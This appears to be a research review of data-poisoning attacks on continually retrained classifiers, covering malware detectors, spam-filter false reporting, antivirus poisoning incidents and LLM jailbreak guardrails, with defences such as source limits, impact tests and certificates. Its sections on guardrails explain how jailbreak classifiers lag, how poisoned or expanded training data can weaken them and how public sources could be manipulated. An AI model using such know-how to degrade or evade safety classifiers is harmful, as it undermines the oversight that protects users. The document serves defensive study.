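| DeepSets, which can also read features unseen in training | 0.481 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 0.367 |
| MalSets, a version of DeepSets whose malware score cannot fall when code is added | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0.384 |

Monthly retraining on unmodified malware gave almost no protection. Among the detectors whose scores could fall when code was added, only RAMDA kept the evasion rate below 95%, at 64.4%. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added random pieces of code evaded these detectors 62.3% of the time on average.

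### Do correctly labelled attack samples do harm?

In these experiments, training on the modified malware made most detectors harder to evade. The evasion rate fell by about 74 percentage points for DRMD, 72 for DeepSets and 17 for HCC, but did not fall for DREBIN.

The lower F1 scores look like evidence of harm. But they appear to count the modified malware, so a detector would lose points whenever malware got through, even if retraining had done no damage. We can estimate this part of the loss. If F is the score without an attacker and e is the evasion rate, removing a share e of the correct detections and leaving everything else unchanged gives:

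expected F1 = 2(1 − e) / (2/F − e)

For DRMD, this is 0.342, compared with an actual score of 0.323. For DeepSets, it is 0.386 compared with 0.367, and for DeepDrebin 0.187 compared with 0.174. Evasion therefore explains nearly all of the decline. Other harm, such as false alarms on honest apps that contain the grafted code, can account for only about two points. (The estimate is rough because it treats the 30 months as one.)

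DRMD achieved an F1 score of 0.323 on the modified malware by learning from the attack. With an evasion rate of 100%, a detector that retrained only on the originals would have scored zero.

The attacker who avoided the analysts had mixed results. Against DeepSets, the evasion rate stayed at 24.5%, but the F1 score fell to 0.303, well below the 0.386 expected from evasion alone. The detector may have received fewer useful labels, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. DRMD did slightly better against this attacker than against the one who stopped early, with an evasion rate of 20.7% and an F1 score of 0.341.

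Whether a correct label helps the detector or the attacker depends on which files the attacker alters. Herzog and colleagues altered malware, and detectors trained on those files with the label "malicious" learned to treat the disguise as a sign of malware. When Yang and colleagues altered harmless files instead, the label "harmless" led the classifier to treat the trigger as a sign that a file was harmless. Results for samples designed to evade a detector are therefore weak evidence about samples designed to poison it.

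The same caution applies to MalSets. Its scores were identical with and without an attacker, probably because adding code to an app could not lower the malware score MalSets gave it, so the attacker had no reason to change anything. The training data would then have been the same in all three settings. Herzog and colleagues warn that someone could still poison such a detector by adding features typical of malware to harmless apps.

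DeepSets updated each month on only the 400 latest labels. This may have helped it quickly learn to resist the attack, but it should also make it learn faster from deliberately poisoned data.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons helped set each sender's reputation and supplied labels for training the filter's rules.

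Google's Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google observed the false reports and inferred that their senders wanted to move the filter's decision boundary. Bursztein does not say whether the reports got into the training data or changed the filter's verdicts, so his account is good evidence of attempted poisoning but not of success.

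Other webmail services had the same problem earlier. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a bulk mailer, accusing him of manipulating its spam filters by using phony accounts to mark his companies' messages as "not spam". An associate had argued that users wanted the messages because so many had moved them out of their junk folders. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes bots that took over webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes changed labels, which the paper explains lets spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer. Sender reputation can produce this effect without any change to a trained classifier.

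### Crafted files in shared malware services

Antivirus companies exchange samples and verdicts through services such as VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through many companies' scanners. A false verdict can therefore spread from one company to others.

Microsoft published the clearest account of an attack through this route. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, write that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took up to eight hours to correct. They found that the day before, Microsoft's systems had received hundreds of harmless programs into which somebody had inserted fragments of signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise known malware.

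*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that the fragments made Microsoft's automated system treat the files as disguised malware. The system generated new signatures from sections of code that came from the original harmless programs, so the signatures also matched unmodified copies of those programs. The sender had uploaded about 300 such files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April, apparently designed to find weaknesses in the signatures. Two crafted files also appeared in a set of samples that AV-Test, an independent testing organisation, used to evaluate antivirus products.

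The planted data and the resulting errors are well documented in this incident, but Batchelder and Jia describe the attacker's goals as "assumed". The component known to have failed was an automatic signature generator, not a retrained classifier. The incident closely resembles Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, which also turned planted data into rules that blocked legitimate traffic.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) reported that a still-unknown source had caused false detections in its products in 2012 by uploading bad files to VirusTotal. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reported that the affected files included some from the gaming platform Steam. It also reported that anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky of tricking rivals in this way, which the company's chief executive denied. Krebs on Security (2015) later reported, citing the head of the Russian antivirus company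 Dr.Web, that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose competitors who copied others' verdicts.

The evidence is weaker in a case involving ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers discovered mutated copies of one ransomware program on VirusTotal. The copies all had the same compile time and came from a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some did not run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family. An early version of the case study, in a copy kept by Hack Liberty, lists the poisoning of machine learning models as one of the attacker's steps and gives its source as "None". The researchers observed strange files and dubious labels, but it is an inference that any company trained on them or that a model changed as a result.

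### What happened to Tay

Tay was a chatbot, not a classifier, but its case is relevant to how easily people can mistake other failures for data poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting offensive messages. The company took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Many of Tay's offensive messages did not require it to learn from users. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". eWeek adds that Tay later generated offensive messages of its own. These might have come from training on users' posts, but a chatbot can also produce such messages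 in reply to a hostile conversation, or from material it learned before release.

Users clearly manipulated what Microsoft's chatbot Tay wrote, but the public accounts do not establish that they altered its training data. Microsoft admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", which would fit either explanation.

### Why there are so few records

Operators have good reasons to say little, since a detailed report can teach attackers how a filter works and damage the operator's reputation. Taylor and colleagues note that Google could have helped users find misclassified mail by sorting their spam folders by score, but that this would also have helped spammers who send themselves test messages. Antivirus companies discussed the crafted files at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, according to Kaspersky Lab.

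Operators often cannot be sure whether an error came from an attack or an accident. Taylor and colleagues describe how a new spam campaign can corrupt a training set by accident. If fewer than half of the recipients report the messages, most copies may enter the training data as legitimate mail. A false-voting campaign would leave the same wrong labels. iTnews reports that the damage from deliberate attacks on antivirus software is hard to assess, because the software produces false detections for many reasons and companies often correct them after only a few customers are affected.

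Even a company that knows what to look for may be unable to tell whether its software has been used in an attack. After the 2013 attacks, Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that someone had used Microsoft's software against another company's programs. They found six suspicious events but "nothing conclusive".

To show that poison changed a classifier, an operator would have to keep the old training data, identify the suspect examples, retrain without them and compare the two models. None of the incidents above has a published comparison like this, and none is known to have involved an acquisition function selecting the planted examples.

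The incidents that become public are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. Microsoft's customers noticed when their printer software stopped working, and a surge of false reports stands out in Gmail's data. Targeted attacks and unused backdoors would produce no such signal. The number of known incidents is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often attackers have poisoned a deployed classifier.

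## Do the classifiers that guard language models face the same problem?

They do, because their developers also update them by training on text that hostile users write. Many companies protect a language model with separate classifiers, often called guardrails. An input classifier checks each request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. They are often meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse.

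Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes guardrail classifiers that are themselves language models. Anthropic generated artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, and fine-tuned the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected that people would find new jailbreaks and that it would have to improve its systems quickly in response.

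Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a small, separate classifier much more often.

### How fast a frozen guardrail goes out of date

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and then froze it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

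A detector that retrained every week on its own predictions missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the frozen detector missed about 4%. Weekly retraining on true labels also gave a miss rate of 0.3%, so human labels brought no measurable benefit.

The researchers attribute this to slow drift, but the data probably made self-training look easier than it is. They simulated 3,000 of the jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten from a set of 76 known jailbreaks, according to how users of a jailbreak-sharing website had voted, and paired each with a different harmful request. Later weeks therefore repeated much of the earlier wording. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who did might be able to mislead it gradually, as Carlini did with the series of images from dog to cat.

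To handle sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second system that needs no training. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it found some new attacks that the self-trained detector had missed. Because of its false alarms, the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, not to retrain a classifier automatically.

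### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to update a guardrail after seeing very few examples of a new attack. Their strongest version has three steps:

1. Collect at least one successful jailbreak of the new type.
2. Have a language model write many variants of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers generated 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
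3. Fine-tune the input classifier on the original, the variants and a supply of harmless requests.

They tested this on six types of jailbreak and three language models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions of each type, meant to imitate attackers who change their methods in response, succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

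The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection, which the original classifier had probably never seen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the good result may come partly from the classifier getting used to that collection.

Rapid Response also depends on noticing the first successful attacks. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them, and they used another language model as the judge. They caution that the method may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the developer learns of the jailbreak too late. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work might design attacks around them.

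### How Anthropic used it

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's own test of the method. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system and split them in half by date. It generated variants of the earlier prompts and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, since a deployed classifier is also trained on past prompts and used on later ones.

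The update made the classifier flag more harmless requests. On a set of advanced biology questions, its false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Those questions are close to the subject the classifier guards, so the rate for ordinary users would be much lower. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples in the training data could probably reverse the increase.

Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic said it could often fix a weakness within one to ten days, but that attacks requiring new kinds of defence could take weeks or months to address.

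This speed matters to Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic assumed that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to respond. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks that work across a whole subject to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. Delaying each update for a longer inspection would make poisoning harder but leave known jailbreaks open for longer.

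Anthropic finds new cases by monitoring conversations, paying researchers who report jailbreaks, and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets. All three channels bring in text from outsiders. Anyone can post on a public forum, but the reward programme required an invitation.

### A guardrail updated in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese technology company Sangfor has been updating in this way on live traffic. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so the paper is a vendor's report on its own product.

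The system looks for jailbreaks in an unfamiliar form and for harmful topics that the guardrail never learned to recognise. Sangfor's security team confirms each new threat, then supplies a description and at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training records, half harmful and half harmless. Other automated checks look for badly formed or wrongly labelled records. The system then retrains the guardrail on the new records and those from earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced.

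Sangfor deployed the original version, v0, on 30 March 2026. The study follows six updates made between April and June, each prompted by a threat that v0 or a later version had let through. The F1 scores were:

| New threat, in order | v0 | Version trained on the threat | Final version, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.727 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| False claims about territory | 0.216 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
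| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.610 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Help with gambling | 0.524 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Role-play | 0.841 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 0.580 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The guardrail kept nearly everything it had learned, since no score fell by more than 0.006 after later updates. Each round started from the same base model and trained on the records from all rounds so far, which avoids most catastrophic forgetting but makes the training set grow. v6 scored higher than v0 on five of six public tests of general safety screening and 0.002 lower on the sixth.

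Ming and colleagues also report how often the guardrail blocked harmless requests for two of the threats, and both rates fell after the updates. For role-play, the rate fell from 67% to 1.7%. For gambling, it fell from 18% to 1.5%, while the share of harmful requests the guardrail caught rose from 43% to 99%. These rates come from test sets about the new threats, so they don't show how often the guardrail blocks ordinary traffic.

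Some of the success comes from how the researchers chose which results to report. The system normally deploys a version only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 0.95, so every score in the middle column had to be high. The researchers also selected the six threats from 15 that arose in those months. The system dealt with 14 of the 15. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and human staff then took over.

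Sangfor also built the test sets for the six threats, mostly from its own traffic. As a check, the researchers reproduced three published jailbreak methods that resemble the three disguises in the table. The guardrail's scores on those rose from 0.71–0.82 to 0.92–0.97, so it had learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's data. No comparable outside test existed for the three harmful topics.

A rival system that updates only when requests look unusual scored just 0.188 on the false claims about territory. These claims look like ordinary text, so its detector never triggered an update. Uncertainty sampling can similarly miss mistakes that a model makes confidently.

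### Who controls the public sources?

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) removes human confirmation altogether. The system stores known jailbreaks, harmful answers and summaries of attack methods, and uses language models to compare new requests and answers with them. It doesn't retrain a model, but new entries still change its verdicts, so it raises the same question about where the data come from.

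At regular intervals, perhaps weekly or monthly, the system searches for public jailbreak datasets, selects some based on signs of popularity, and copies their contents. It also uses titles and abstracts to find new research papers, then summarises the attacks they describe. When the output check catches a harmful answer whose request got past the input check, the system saves the request as a candidate entry.

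With an older language model as the target, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, the best of the other guardrails tested. It also wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In a separate test, GuardrailAgent started with empty stores and learned only from its own output checks. It detected 3.3% of attacks at the start and 80% after about 90 hostile prompts.

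Anyone can publish a dataset, and even a popular one can contain incorrect entries. Publishers can also change a good dataset later or lose control of it, as happened with the expired web addresses that Carlini and colleagues studied. A research paper may have passed peer review, but the system selects papers by subject, and the system's summary can introduce errors.

Chang and colleagues tested the system against attackers who reworded their prompts or added instructions meant to confuse it, and its detection held up well. Those attackers changed only the incoming requests, not the public sources. The researchers acknowledge that the defence itself could become a target for manipulation. Because the entries are separate, an operator who finds a bad one can delete it, whereas removing the influence of a bad training example usually means retraining the model.

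### How expansion multiplies each case

Suppose a developer collects n cases, b of them bad, and has a language model expand each into k variants. The training set also contains H other examples that the developer doesn't expand. If every variant of a bad case is also bad, the bad share of the training set is:

kb / (kn + H)

If a developer collects 20 cases, one of them bad, and trains on them as they are alongside 20,000 other examples, about 0.005% of the training data is bad. If the developer first turns each case into 1,000 variants, the bad share rises to 2.5%, about 500 times as much. In the earlier email example, an acquisition function multiplied the attacker's share by 20.

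Expansion multiplies good and bad cases alike, so the share of bad cases among those collected remains one in 20. But expansion gives the few collected cases more weight relative to everything else the classifier has learned. The method is meant to do this, because a single new jailbreak would otherwise have little effect among thousands of older examples. The larger number of bad examples may also matter in itself, as the 250-document study found for backdoors in language models.

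Expansion also adds variety. Peng and colleagues compared training on 1,000 variants of each jailbreak with training on the same amount of data made by repeating the originals. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after training on the repeated originals and 1.3% after training on the variants, so variety accounts for the difference. Variants teach the classifier what a group of attacks has in common, but variants of a misleading case may spread its error to inputs that the case alone would not have affected. In experiments on this kind of updating, *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that poisoning about 1% of the training data caused high rates of both false alarms and missed jailbreaks.

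After the expansion, Sangfor's system selects which generated records to train on. The current guardrail classifies each record eight times, and the system keeps every record the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the others. In the gambling update, 2,080 of the 4,000 records were difficult for the guardrail, and they made up 76% of the 2,740 kept. Training on those 2,740 worked about as well as training on all 4,000. But if a record has a false label, the guardrail's correct answer can count as a mistake, so this step is likely to keep the record if the earlier checks miss it.

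Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat before expansion because they believe this keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison. They give this as a reason for the design, not as a test result. Checking before expansion certainly takes the least time. People can examine 30 examples closely in the two hours available, while reading 4,000 records at one a minute would take about 67 hours. Anything they overlook is harder to catch later, because the automated checks judge the new records against the same description and examples that produced them.

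## Which defences work, and how much adaptation do they cost?

Existing defences work best against attacks that lower a classifier's overall accuracy. They are much less effective against clean-label backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Most defences also slow adaptation, because they reject or delay new data and can't always distinguish poisoned data from concept drift. An operator can apply defences before training, during labelling, during an update or before releasing the new version.

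### Checking and limiting sources

Provenance checks establish where an example came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The hashes that publishers added to web datasets after the warning from Carlini and colleagues do this for files that have a known earlier version. A newly arrived email has no earlier version to compare it with, so provenance in online training mostly means recording who sent each example, who labelled it and when it arrived. The operator can use these records to limit each source's contribution and to remove a source's data later, but the records don't block poison.

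Limiting how much data the detector learns from each source makes it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the data. On the web server that Kloft and Laskov studied, an attacker needed to add between 840 and 2,600 requests a day. If the detector learned from at most ten requests per address per day, the attacker would need between 84 and 260 addresses instead of one. The attacker would need fewer if the limit also discarded honest requests. An attacker who controls many hijacked accounts can still get around such a limit, as the bots that voted "not spam" on webmail services did.

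Limits on each source's influence reduce adaptation somewhat, because the detector learns less from large legitimate sources, such as an office whose staff share one address. The limits need to apply to each update as well as to the data as a whole, because an attacker can send all the poisoned data in one burst.

### Why removing outliers conflicts with adaptation

Outlier removal discards examples that look unlike the rest of the data. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) cites earlier work in which this method detected poisoned examples effectively when the attacker had not tried to make them look normal.

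*Double-Cross Attacks* points out that outlier filtering conflicts with the purpose of active learning. A classifier needs unusual examples to keep up with change, and an outlier filter removes them. In the malware experiments by Yang and colleagues, a drift detector ranked files by how unfamiliar they were, and analysts inspected the top 500. An outlier filter using the same ranking would have discarded those 500 files, removing some poison but also the new malware families that the detector most needed to learn.

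An operator can send outliers to a person instead of discarding them. This keeps examples of new malware families, but the reviewer will also approve clean-label poison unless it looks suspicious. The operator can also hold an unusual example until similar ones arrive from independent sources. This makes poisoning harder because a real malware campaign usually reaches many victims, while a single attacker has to imitate many senders. However, the detector learns about each new campaign later.

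### Rejecting examples that do harm

Operators can also measure what an example does to the classifier, however ordinary it looks. Nelson and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes in 2008 and called it Reject On Negative Impact. For each new email, the procedure was:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
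3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Average this over five draws, and reject the new email if the damage is large.

The small training sets make the effect visible, since one email among 21 changes a filter far more than one among 10,001. About half of the test emails were legitimate. Each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of these that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two values would have caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam. But Nelson and colleagues saw the gap only after the test, so a cut-off chosen in advance might work less well.

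In the 2010 experiments, this kind of test missed most focused attacks. It would probably also miss the boiling frog attack, in which no single example does much harm.

The test can also reject useful examples. If spammers start sending fake invoices, training on them will raise the spam scores of words that also occur in real invoices. The filter may then do worse on older mail, so the test may reject spam that the filter needs to learn from. To avoid this, the operator has to keep adding recent, carefully checked mail to the test set.

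Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's cut-offs instead of its training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new cut-offs might still separate them. The filter trained on half of the mail and used the other half to set the cut-offs. It no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

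### Making selection less predictable

An active learner can randomly choose some of the examples it sends for labelling, so that an attacker can't use up all the labels. When Müller and Böttinger attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, all 500 images that the learner chose for labelling were planted. If it had chosen half of them at random, fewer than five of those roughly 250 images would have been planted.

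This mixture does less against a small backdoor attack. Zhi and colleagues planted only 50 images, and entropy sampling selected about 45 of them in its first 100 labels. A half-and-half mixture would still give 50 of those labels to the most uncertain images, and nearly all 50 could go to planted images.

The learner could instead draw at random from a wide band of uncertain examples. Suppose it needs 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 images and draws them from the 5,000 most uncertain. Each planted image in that band would have a 20% chance of being picked, so the learner would pick about 10 of the 50, compared with about 5 if it picked from the whole pool at random. But many of its labels would go to images it already classifies fairly confidently. Zhi and colleagues compared fixed rankings with purely random selection but did not test a mixture of the two.

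Switching between acquisition functions may also help, since margin sampling picked far fewer of the images designed to have high entropy. But the functions have to differ enough, as least confidence sampling picked even more of those images than entropy sampling did.

The loss from picking examples at random depends on how much the classifier gains from choosing them. In the experiments by Alam and colleagues, labelling random examples instead of uncertain ones lost roughly half of the gain on Android malware, but almost none of it on the Windows families from 2018.

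### Using several labellers

Several labellers can outvote one who makes a mistake. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Using three labellers per example cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the cost. On a fixed budget, the classifier therefore learns from a third as many examples. The operator can save money by asking a third labeller only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time. This gives the same error rate for an average of 2.18 labels per example.

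A dishonest labeller weakens this protection considerably. If one of the three always gives the attacker's answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

That is almost twice the error rate of a single honest labeller, although much better than relying on the dishonest one alone.

Lin and colleagues ask for extra labels only when a newly trained model does worse than the previous one on a secret test set. Three independent labellers then re-examine the new examples, and the system discards any on which they disagree. If all three agree on a label different from the original one, the system treats the original labeller as less reliable.

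Lin and colleagues use three labellers because people classify CIFAR-10 images correctly about 94% of the time, so at least one of the three will almost certainly be right. However, if their errors are independent, all three would agree on the right answer for only about 83% of images (0.94³), so the system would discard about one unpoisoned image in six. These are likely to be the ambiguous images near the decision boundary, which active learning is designed to select.

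In the experiment, one of eleven labellers called every aeroplane a frog. A model trained on randomly selected images stayed at around 50% accuracy, while the full method reached 89% with about a third of the images. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit. If the labellers had shared the work evenly, only about 9% of the aeroplanes would have been mislabelled by the malicious labeller, which should not normally reduce accuracy to chance. A classifier that called everything a frog would score 50%, so the malicious labeller may have supplied most of the labels.

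None of this stops clean-label poisoning, as the Double-Cross experiment with paid workers showed. The researchers note that training workers to recognise a trigger would be difficult because the attacker can change what it looks like.

### Four filters for streaming updates

With streaming updates, a filter must accept or reject each example as it arrives. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses when four such defences can stop an attacker from moving a logistic regression model to chosen weights, such as the opposite of the correct ones. The attacker knows the model, the data stream and the defence.

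Each update moves the weights in the direction y·x, which is the example's features if its label is +1 and their negative if its label is −1. The attacker therefore needs examples for which y·x points from the current weights towards the target. If the filter accepts such examples however small their features are, each halving of the remaining distance takes about the same number of examples, so poisoning is rapid. If no combination of accepted examples moves the weights in that direction, the attacker can't reach the target, however many examples they use.

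| Defence | Accepts | Poisoning is rapid | Target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Inputs whose features are not too large overall | Always | Never |
| Honest labeller | Inputs within the size limit, with the labeller's label | If correctly labelled examples, including very small ones, push towards the target | If no combination of correctly labelled examples does |
| Distance from class average | Examples close to the average of their labelled class | If the accepted region for either class includes zero | If the limit is tight and both class averages push away from the target |
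| Slab | Examples close to their class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | If the accepted region for either class includes zero | If neither region includes zero and the target requires a push the opposite way along that line |

An example with one feature shows why zero matters. Suppose the feature averages +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so the correct weight is positive. If the filter only accepts examples within 0.8 of their class average, spam must lie between 0.2 and 1.8, and legitimate mail between −1.8 and −0.2. Then y·x is always positive, so every accepted example raises the weight, whoever sent it. If the limit is 1.2, an attacker can send an example at −0.2 labelled "spam", which lowers the weight, and repeat this until the weight becomes negative.

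The last two filters are the same when the data has only one feature. Clean examples with hundreds of features differ from their class average in many ways unrelated to their class, so a limit on total distance has to be loose to accept them. The slab filter doesn't measure those differences. In tests on medical measurements, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, it could keep the model away from the attacker's target while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

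The slab filter also ignores any changes an attacker makes in the other directions, which could include a backdoor trigger. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks on general accuracy and left backdoors and attacks on single inputs to future work.

In a second set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions. Error rates were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the clean examples, so even a well-chosen filter usually discarded 10% or 30% of them. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the attacker move the model quickly. Concept drift would probably increase the loss of clean examples, because the filters used class averages from an initial clean dataset and would reject new examples that had moved too far from those averages.

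### Why easy problems are safer

The damage also depends on how quickly clean examples correct the model. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme cases. In both, the filter is a size limit and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the easy case, the only feature is +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains all the information the model needs. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, or about one error per poisoned example.

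The hard case has 10,000 features, and each clean example uses only one of them. Here the attacker can almost certainly make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples. For every 10,000 clean examples, each weight gets about one push in the right direction, of size 1 at most. Over the same period the attacker sends 1,000 examples, each spread thinly across all the features. Each of them can push every weight the wrong way by up to 0.01, for a total of up to 10. (The real pushes are smaller, because updates shrink as the model comes to fit the examples.)

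The tests with real data followed this pattern. The medical task, with nine features, had the lowest error rates, and the film reviews had the highest. With weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on the reviews than there were poisoned examples. A spam filter that tracks thousands of rare words is probably more like the film reviews than the medical task.

### Rejecting surprises and combining models

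Collinge and colleagues use the model's own predictions as a filter. The model skips an example if it gives the supplied label a probability below a threshold. They tested a threshold of 0.1 on a classifier for handwritten digits, with an attack designed to make it confuse 6 and 9. Without the filter, the error rate between those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With the filter, the attack had no effect, and the filter did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

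The test did not include concept drift, under which this filter could do serious harm. If the detector gives a file a 2% probability of being malicious and an analyst then labels it "malicious", the filter will reject the correction, so the detector can never learn from its most confident mistakes. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold makes the model adapt less well to drift. The filter also offers little protection against the poison used in active learning attacks, because examples near the decision boundary have probabilities well above 0.1.

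Their other defence combines a fast classifier and a slow one:

combined prediction = λ × fast prediction + (1 − λ) × slow prediction

The system adjusts λ according to how well the combination performs on 200 trusted examples. In the test, the fast classifier's learning rate was 0.1 and the slow one's was 0.0001. Before the attack, λ was 0.92, so the combination relied almost entirely on the fast classifier. When poisoned examples began to arrive, λ gradually fell to 0.08, which reduced the damage. It rose again once the fast classifier recovered.

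This design adapts quickly in normal conditions but very slowly during an attack. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the slow classifier is almost static. In the simple averaging model, an estimate moves halfway to a new value after seven points at a learning rate of 0.1, but after about 6,900 at 0.0001. The trusted examples also have to stay current. If they are out of date, a fast classifier that correctly follows the drift will seem to be getting worse, and the system will switch to the slow one. A backdoor would not cause a switch unless the trusted examples contained its trigger.

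Training a model to be less sensitive to small changes in an image can also weaken an attack. Double-Cross tested this on CIFAR-10. The attack still succeeded 15.5% or 23.2% of the time, depending on the strength of the pattern, compared with more than 60% under ordinary training. The more resistant model classified 90% of ordinary images correctly, and the standard one 95%.

### What a certificate guarantees

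The tests above used particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed where those failed. A certificate is a proof that no attacker within stated limits can do more damage than a computed upper bound. Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for streaming updates against an adaptive attacker who sees the model's exact state before choosing each poisoned point.

They start by choosing a function V that assigns a number to every possible state θ of the model. They then calculate:

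bound = largest possible value of [damage(θ) + expected V(next θ) − V(θ)]

The maximum covers every state and every poisoned point z that the attacker may send. Over a long stream, the increases and decreases in V cancel out, so the average of the expression in brackets equals the average damage. That average can't exceed the maximum, so no strategy can give the attacker more average damage than the bound.

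The averaging model gives a simple example. Let the true average be 0, the learning rate η and the attacker's share of the points v. No poisoned point can exceed r, and the damage is the shift θ itself. Honest points average 0, so:

expected next θ = (1 − η)θ + ηvz

If V(θ) = θ/η, the expression in brackets becomes:

θ + (1 − η)θ/η + vz − θ/η = vz

The largest possible value is v·r, which matches the limit given earlier for this model.

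Classifiers don't have such a simple solution, so Bose and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the V that gives the lowest bound. Any V gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful. They calculated certificates for linear classifiers of digits, clothing and photographs, and for linear models that score the quality of a language model's answers. The image tests covered poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The attacks they tried did less damage than the certified bounds. The gap could mean the bounds are loose or that stronger attacks exist.

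The certificates also help an operator choose the learning rate and regulariser. Bose and colleagues look for settings that minimise:

loss on clean data + κ × certified loss under attack

A larger κ gives more weight to safety. It can lead to settings that limit how far each new point moves the model, which also slows the model's response to real change. The researchers chose the settings on similar tasks before seeing the real data, for example by using four other pairs of digits before testing the classifier on 1s and 7s.

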